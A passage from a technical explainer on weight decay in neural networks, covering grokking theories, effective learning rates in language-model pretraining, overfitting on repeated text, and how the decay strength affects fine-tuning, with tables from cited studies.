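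Decay can even prevent this. At the end of training, the useful input supplies a fraction 1 − λ/(εq) of the target output, or nothing if that is negative. Here q is the share of the label variation that the noise inputs can't explain, which is about 0.1 with 400 examples and 360 noise inputs. With λ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the fraction is 0.9 and the model reaches 95% test accuracy. With ε = 0.01, it is zero and test accuracy stays low. The theorem assumes fewer noise inputs than examples, so it doesn't describe an overparameterised network. With more noise inputs than examples, Gning and Dohmatob find that the useful input ends up having no effect on the model's output.

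Even when weight decay ends the delay, the smaller norm may not be what directly improves predictions. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) compared networks with matched norms in a 30-run control experiment. It concludes that the signal immediately before generalisation is a fall in spectral entropy, meaning that a few directions come to dominate the network's internal representation.

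This would fit a preference for low rank. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* also cites work that found delayed generalisation with penalties on rank and on the number of non-zero weights. In the statistical theory of *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026), the late improvement is larger when the penalty favours sparse solutions more strongly and when the true function is sparser, so the benefit depends on whether the penalty suits the task.

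### A theory for deeper networks

*A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin, 2026) tries to extend the explanation of grokking to a broad class of deep residual networks. The analysis assumes squared loss and gradients computed from the whole training set, so there is no gradient noise. The network's functions must be perfectly smooth, which excludes ReLUs, and one layer must have more weights than the training set has output values. The training loss must also have a stationary point where all the weights are zero.

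Suppose we divide the space of inputs into cells, one around each training example. Error on new data then has three sources: how well the training labels represent their cells, how well the network fits those labels, and how much its predictions vary within each cell. A network that has memorised its data has a small fitting error, but its predictions may vary widely between examples. With weight decay, an upper bound on this variation falls towards a floor. The part of the bound above the floor is multiplied by 1 − 2ηλ at each step, so at η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1 it halves about every 3,500 steps.

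The floor is low if the training gradient and the penalised loss are small and each block of the network is approximately homogeneous, meaning that rescaling its inputs or weights rescales its output in a regular way. Grokking can then occur if the network fits the data early and stays close to a perfect fit long enough for the variation to shrink. The time this takes is proportional to 1/(ηλ), which agrees with the experiments on delay and on small λ.

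The weak point is the proof that training reaches a good fit. Wang and colleagues assume that the weights that fit the training data perfectly separate the starting weights from the region around zero. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, so they must pass close to a perfect fit on the way. This is plausible for a network with output uv and a single training label of 1, because every path from u = v = 2 to zero crosses the curve uv = 1. But each additional label adds an equation that the weights must satisfy. In a network with three weights, one equation leaves a surface, which can separate two regions, while two equations usually leave only a curve, which a path can go around. The assumption therefore fails for typical labels when there are two or more.

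The bound on variation doesn't depend on this assumption, so it still applies to a network that reaches a low loss for other reasons. Wang and colleagues describe their conclusions about grokking as qualitative mechanisms rather than precise predictions for a particular task.

### Is weight decay "never useful" as a regulariser?

D'Angelo and colleagues write in their abstract that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", but in their conclusion they say only that it is "seldom valuable" in that role. Their experiments on image networks support the weaker claim much better.

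For normalised image classifiers trained by SGD, there is strong evidence that the penalty's effect on the final objective isn't the main reason for better predictions. Networks with equal penalised losses had different test errors, and the learning rate still mattered when all the weights had a norm of 1. Copying the norms without any decay also reproduced most of the benefit. These results don't establish the conjecture about the Jacobian.

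"Never" is too strong, because the claim would also have to hold for K-FAC, where the penalty appears to make the learned function less sensitive, and for grokking, where decay can improve predictions without any gradient noise. Sliding along a surface of perfect fits could also be called a change in training dynamics, but the slide follows the gradient of the penalty towards a smaller norm at the same training loss. Krogh and Hertz described the same effect in linear networks in 1991 as a benefit of ordinary weight decay.

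## What does weight decay do in language-model training?

A language model learns to predict each token of a text from the ones before it, and its training loss is the cross-entropy of those predictions. If the model reads every text only once, the training loss is measured on new data, so anything that lowers it should lower the test loss by about the same amount. D'Angelo and colleagues checked this for GPT-2 and found almost no gap between the two losses, even without weight decay.

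Such a model is also far from interpolating its training data. With a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, a common ratio, it can store about 0.2 bits per token, while text that it predicts with a loss of 3 nats per token contains more than 4 bits per token. It is therefore unsurprising that training and test performance improve together in single-pass training, but we still need to explain why weight decay lowers the loss at all.

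### Adam against AdamW

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues compared Adam with AdamW while developing Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, using models with 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters. According to D'Angelo and colleagues, AdamW reached a training loss about 0.02 lower, but it moved ahead only after about 80% of training. That difference means the typical probability of the correct token is about 2% higher, for example 5.1% instead of 5%.

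D'Angelo and colleagues reproduced this with the smaller GPT-2, which they trained for 50,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences, each 256 tokens long. The learning rate rose to 0.0006 over the first 400 steps and then fell to a tenth of that along a cosine curve. Runs with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.3 ended with a lower training loss than the run with λ = 0. An ordinary L2 penalty gave the same benefit, and so did weight decay in SGD with momentum, so the effect doesn't depend on decoupled decay or on Adam.

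The gain is small and depends on λ. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) reports the following results for a model with 130 million parameters:

| λ | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.112 |
| 0.01 | 3.110 |
| 0.05 | 3.103 |
| 0.1 | 3.100 |
| 0.2 | 3.096 |
| 0.5 | 3.106 |

In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), models trained for one pass over 96 billion tokens did not benefit from weight decay, and they converged faster without it.

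### Why the benefit appears late

D'Angelo and colleagues explain the late crossing with a bound for a simpler problem, linear least squares trained by SGD at a constant learning rate η. After t steps, the expected loss above the minimum is at most of the order of

(1 − ημ)ᵗ‖w₀ − w\*‖² + ησ².

Here w₀ is the starting point, w\* is the optimum, μ is a lower bound on the curvature and σ² is a bound on the variance of the gradient noise. The first term is the optimisation bias, which measures how much of the starting distance to the optimum remains. The second is the optimisation variance, the error that gradient noise keeps adding. Both terms describe progress within one training run, unlike statistical bias and variance.

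A higher learning rate reduces the first term faster but increases the second. Weight decay has both effects because it keeps the weights smaller, which raises the effective learning rate.

Suppose that μ = 0.01, σ² = 1 and the squared starting distance is 1. The effective learning rate is 0.01 without weight decay and 0.02 with it. After 50,000 steps, we divide both rates by ten and train each run for another 5,000 steps.

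| Stage | Run | Remaining distance | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | Without decay | 0.0067 | 0.010 | 0.0167 |
| Before the cut | With decay | 0.00005 | 0.020 | 0.0200 |
| After the cut | Without decay | 0.0064 | 0.001 | 0.0074 |
| After the cut | With decay | 0.00004 | 0.002 | 0.0020 |

Before the learning rate is cut, the run with weight decay has made more progress, but its noise gives it the higher loss. The cut removes most of the noise from both runs, and the run with decay ends with a much lower loss. This assumes that the earlier noise fades soon after the cut, which is reasonable if most of it lies in directions of high curvature, where the weights settle quickly.

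The higher rate would also help at the very beginning, when the remaining distance dominates, but in a real run decay has hardly changed the weights by then. In the GPT-2 experiment, λ = 0.1 removed at most 0.006% of each weight per step.

D'Angelo and colleagues found direct evidence that noise can hide progress. They took weights from different points in training and continued training from each with a tiny learning rate, which removes most of the noise. Weights that started with a higher loss than others sometimes ended with a lower one. The least-squares bound doesn't strictly apply to transformers, but this result fits the same explanation.

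### Matching the effective learning rate

If weight decay helps only by raising the effective learning rate, a run without decay should do equally well once its learning rate is adjusted for its larger weights. The GPT-2 runs with copied effective rates, described earlier, are consistent with this in float32. These runs had to match η/‖w‖, the ratio for Adam-type optimisers. When D'Angelo and colleagues instead matched η/‖w‖², the ratio for plain SGD, training diverged early.

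Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, measured how closely loss curves match when runs with and without weight decay have the same effective learning rate. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on web text using AdamW with λ = 0.1. A run with the same learning rate but no decay followed a clearly different loss curve. When they changed only that run's learning rate to match the effective rate of the run with decay, its loss stayed within 0.0048 of the other run's on average. The losses also agreed in the reverse experiment, where they adjusted the learning rate of a run with decay to match a run without it.

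For comparison, changing only the random starting weights altered the loss by 0.011 on average, and changing only the data order altered it by 0.016. The difference of 0.0048 is smaller than both, but the matched runs shared their starting weights and data order, so a perfect equivalence would have produced almost no difference.

The close match is surprising because transformers aren't scale-invariant. Their residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so scaling up one of the two changes the balance between them. The embedding and output layers also depend on the size of their weights. But D'Angelo and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their GPT-2 runs were larger when the weights were smaller, as in a scale-invariant network.

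To find out when the match breaks down, Liu and colleagues ran a second kind of experiment. They gave each run a different learning-rate schedule and rescaled the weights at every step to keep the effective rate the same. In 26 such comparisons, with models of up to a billion parameters and three optimisers, the median difference in loss was 0.0025 and the largest was below 0.005. The following changes weakened the match in the 124-million-parameter model:

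| Setting | Mean difference in loss |
|---|---|
| Default model | 0.0023 |
| Without normalised queries and keys | 0.0052 |
| Also with fixed normalisation gains | 0.0184 |
| Default model, learning rate and norm oscillating 2 times | 0.0028 |
| Default model, learning rate and norm oscillating 32 times | 0.0075 |

Queries and keys are the vectors that an attention layer compares to determine which earlier tokens matter. The default model normalises both. The gains are trainable numbers that multiply the output of a normalisation layer.

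Fixing the gains makes the network more scale-invariant, but it made the match 3.5 times worse, so scale invariance can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network compensates for changes in the size of its weights, though they don't know how. They think this compensation takes time, which would explain why fast oscillations cause larger differences. They tested these conditions only in runs with rescaled weights, so we don't know how much worse the match between runs with and without decay would be in a model that lacks normalised queries and keys.

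Another experiment separates the effective learning rate from the size of the weights. Liu and colleagues matched the weight norm to that of a run with λ = 0.3 for most of training, then made it grow faster, which lowered the effective rate near the end. The final loss was lower than with λ = 0.3 throughout, although the weights ended up larger. The benefit of weight decay here therefore doesn't come from a small final norm. As in the least-squares example, training benefits from an effective rate that starts high and ends low.

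A suitable learning-rate schedule can replace weight decay's effect on the loss, at least in models of this size, as it can in normalised image networks. These results concern only the loss, and models with matching loss curves may still differ in their weights, internal representations and performance on other tasks.

### Repeated text brings overfitting back

High-quality text is limited, so developers increasingly train language models on the same text several times. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied an extreme case by training models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text. If each parameter can store 3.6 bits, the largest model could store about 25 bits per token, several times what it would need to memorise the text. It is therefore overparameterised, unlike most large language models.

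With the usual λ of 0.1, these models overfitted. After enough passes, the validation loss rose while the training loss kept falling. Even with the best number of passes for each size, the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues then tuned the learning rate, the number of passes and λ together, and the validation loss fell steadily as model size increased. The table gives their best settings. The last column, calculated from their batch size, gives the number of passes in 1/(ηλ) steps at the highest learning rate. Decay alone would shrink the weights to about 37% of their size in that time.

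| Parameters | Learning rate | Passes | Best λ | 1/(ηλ), in passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 300 million | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 600 million | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.4 |

The best λ for the two largest models is 32 times the usual value of 0.1, which has very little effect in such short runs. For the 300-million-parameter model, the best run with λ = 0.1 had a learning rate of 0.001 and lasted eight passes over the data. Older updates fade over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, which in that run is 10,000 steps, or about 13 passes. At the tuned settings, they fade within a single pass, which may make it harder for the model to memorise particular texts.

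Other experiments on repeated text also had better results with strong decay. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a 257-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens. Its validation loss was 3.88 with λ = 0.1 and 3.42 with much stronger decay, though they also retuned the learning rate and the number of passes. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) found that λ = 0.1 did not prevent overfitting and that results improved steadily as λ rose to 0.5. The billion-parameter models that didn't benefit from decay in a single pass did much worse without it when trained for 96 passes over one billion tokens.

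Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, isolated the effect of λ by keeping the learning rate and other training settings the same. They trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters for up to 16 passes. In their simplest formula, repetition adds

P × R × N/U

to the validation loss, where R is the number of passes after the first, N is the number of parameters, U is the number of different tokens and P is a constant that they fit to the results. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%. According to this formula, 16 passes with λ = 1.0 add about as much loss as five or six passes with λ = 0.1.

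In a single pass, λ = 1.0 gave a higher loss than λ = 0.1 at every compute budget, so strong decay helps only if it prevents enough overfitting to make up for this. The fitted law predicts that, with 250 million unique tokens, the two settings break even at about 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. At 10¹⁹ operations, the perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) was 20.3 with λ = 1.0 and 23.1 with λ = 0.1. Lovelace and colleagues used the best predicted model size and number of passes for each λ in this test, so the difference doesn't come from λ alone.

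Very strong decay isn't always necessary on repeated text. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one billion tokens. With batches of 64 sequences, λ = 0.3 was best after one pass and still best after 20 passes, when the validation loss reached its minimum. Stronger decay mattered more with batches of 512 sequences and with less data.

Two differences in training may reconcile Min's result with that of Kim and colleagues, whose 300-million-parameter model had the same ratio of parameters to tokens and did best at λ = 1.6. Min's run had about six times as many steps, so at the same learning rate, λ = 0.3 would give roughly the same total decay as λ = 1.6 in the shorter run. Min also reshuffled the text before every pass, while Kim and colleagues kept it in the same order, and reshuffling by itself reduced overfitting.

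Gradient noise may provide some of the same regularisation as weight decay. In Min's experiment, the training loss with larger batches eventually fell below that with smaller ones, but the validation loss remained higher. Min attributes this to weaker regularisation from gradient noise. The results also depended on which weights decayed. The original settings exempted the embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens. Applying decay to them too lowered the best validation loss from 2.971 to 2.951, and the model reached it on the 32nd pass instead of the 24th.

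### Does training loss rise as validation loss falls?

Kim and colleagues report that with strong weight decay, both the training and the validation loss fell more slowly at first, then dropped rapidly near the end and finished below those of the run with weak decay. Under the classical explanation, strong decay would instead raise the loss on the repeated training text and lower it on new text.

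That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay, because for the 300-million-parameter model, the run with λ = 1.6 also had three times the learning rate and twice as many passes as the run with λ = 0.1. More passes normally lower the training loss, so this run might have fitted the repeated text better for that reason alone.

Kim and colleagues add that the same thing happened when they raised only λ and kept the other settings at their best values for λ = 0.1. This would be a joint improvement on reused data, which the simple explanation for single-pass training doesn't cover. But they mention it briefly and without figures, so it is only tentative evidence that the training loss improves too. The other experiments on repeated text don't settle the question, because their comparisons of λ use validation loss.

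An improvement in both training and validation loss would not contradict the monotonicity proof, because the training loss is still falling after eight passes. A higher effective learning rate could bring the run with strong decay closer to its own minimum in the same number of steps. With many more passes, the run with weak decay would probably reach the lower training loss, while its validation loss would get worse.

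Weight decay can reduce memorisation even in a single pass over the data. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) tested finished models on their training text and on new text. The loss was lower on the training text, and this gap shrank steadily as λ rose from 0 to 1. The training curve doesn't show the gap, because it records the loss on each text before the model has learned from it.

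### The best λ for later fine-tuning

Before using a pretrained language model, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the tasks it should perform. Han and colleagues asked whether the λ that gives the lowest pretraining loss also gives the best model after fine-tuning. They pretrained models with different values of λ and fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including six that require written-out reasoning. The table gives the best λ for pretraining loss and for average performance on the reasoning tasks.

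| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In both columns, weaker decay works better when training is longer, perhaps partly because a longer run gives decay more steps to act. The two OLMo-2 models had the same peak learning rate, 0.0004, but trained for about 14,000 and 100,000 steps. Multiplying the learning rate, the number of steps and the best λ for pretraining loss gives 3.4 for the shorter run and 4.0 for the longer one. The close agreement is partly luck, because Han and colleagues tried only four values of λ in the longer run and used a different learning-rate schedule.

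The learning rate may also explain why Han and colleagues preferred a λ above 0.1 at 20 tokens per parameter, while Lovelace and colleagues found that stronger decay raised the loss in a single pass. Neither group retuned the learning rate for each λ in these comparisons. If the product of the learning rate and λ matters, the best λ will be smaller in experiments with a higher learning rate.

The conflict between pretraining and fine-tuning is clearest in the longer runs:

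| λ | Validation loss after pretraining | Accuracy on five benchmarks before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 56% |

By both measures, λ = 0.1 was best before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the models with λ = 0.3 and λ = 1.0 did noticeably better on the reasoning tasks than the λ = 0.1 model, and λ = 0.3 was best. The λ = 0.1 model came from an earlier project, while Han and colleagues trained the others, which complicates the comparison. But stronger decay also helped in the shorter runs. The benefit persisted when they pretrained OLMo-2 at three learning rates, and when they varied the learning rate, batch size and weight decay during fine-tuning.

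Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text similar to its training data. Performance after fine-tuning also depends on how easily the model can reuse what it has learned, which may differ between models with the same loss. Han and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the models' internal representations to recognise the topic or sentiment of a text. These classifiers were generally more accurate for models trained with stronger weight decay, so the information was easier to extract, and their accuracy correlated strongly with performance after fine-tuning.

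Stronger decay also lowered the rank of the product of each attention layer's query and key matrices, which determines which tokens the model attends to. With λ = 1.0, about half as many directions accounted for 95% of the sum of this product's singular values. This is expected if penalising two factors favours a low-rank product, as argued earlier. Han and colleagues suggest that such a model captures more general patterns and less noise from the pretraining text. They note that their evidence for these mechanisms is only correlational, because they couldn't change the rank or the representations separately.

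Models that adapted better to the new tasks sometimes lost more of their earlier abilities. The experiments covered models with up to four billion parameters, trained on at most 140 tokens per parameter, so the best λ could be different for much larger models or longer training. Han and colleagues expect that in such cases a much lower pretraining loss may matter more than adaptability.
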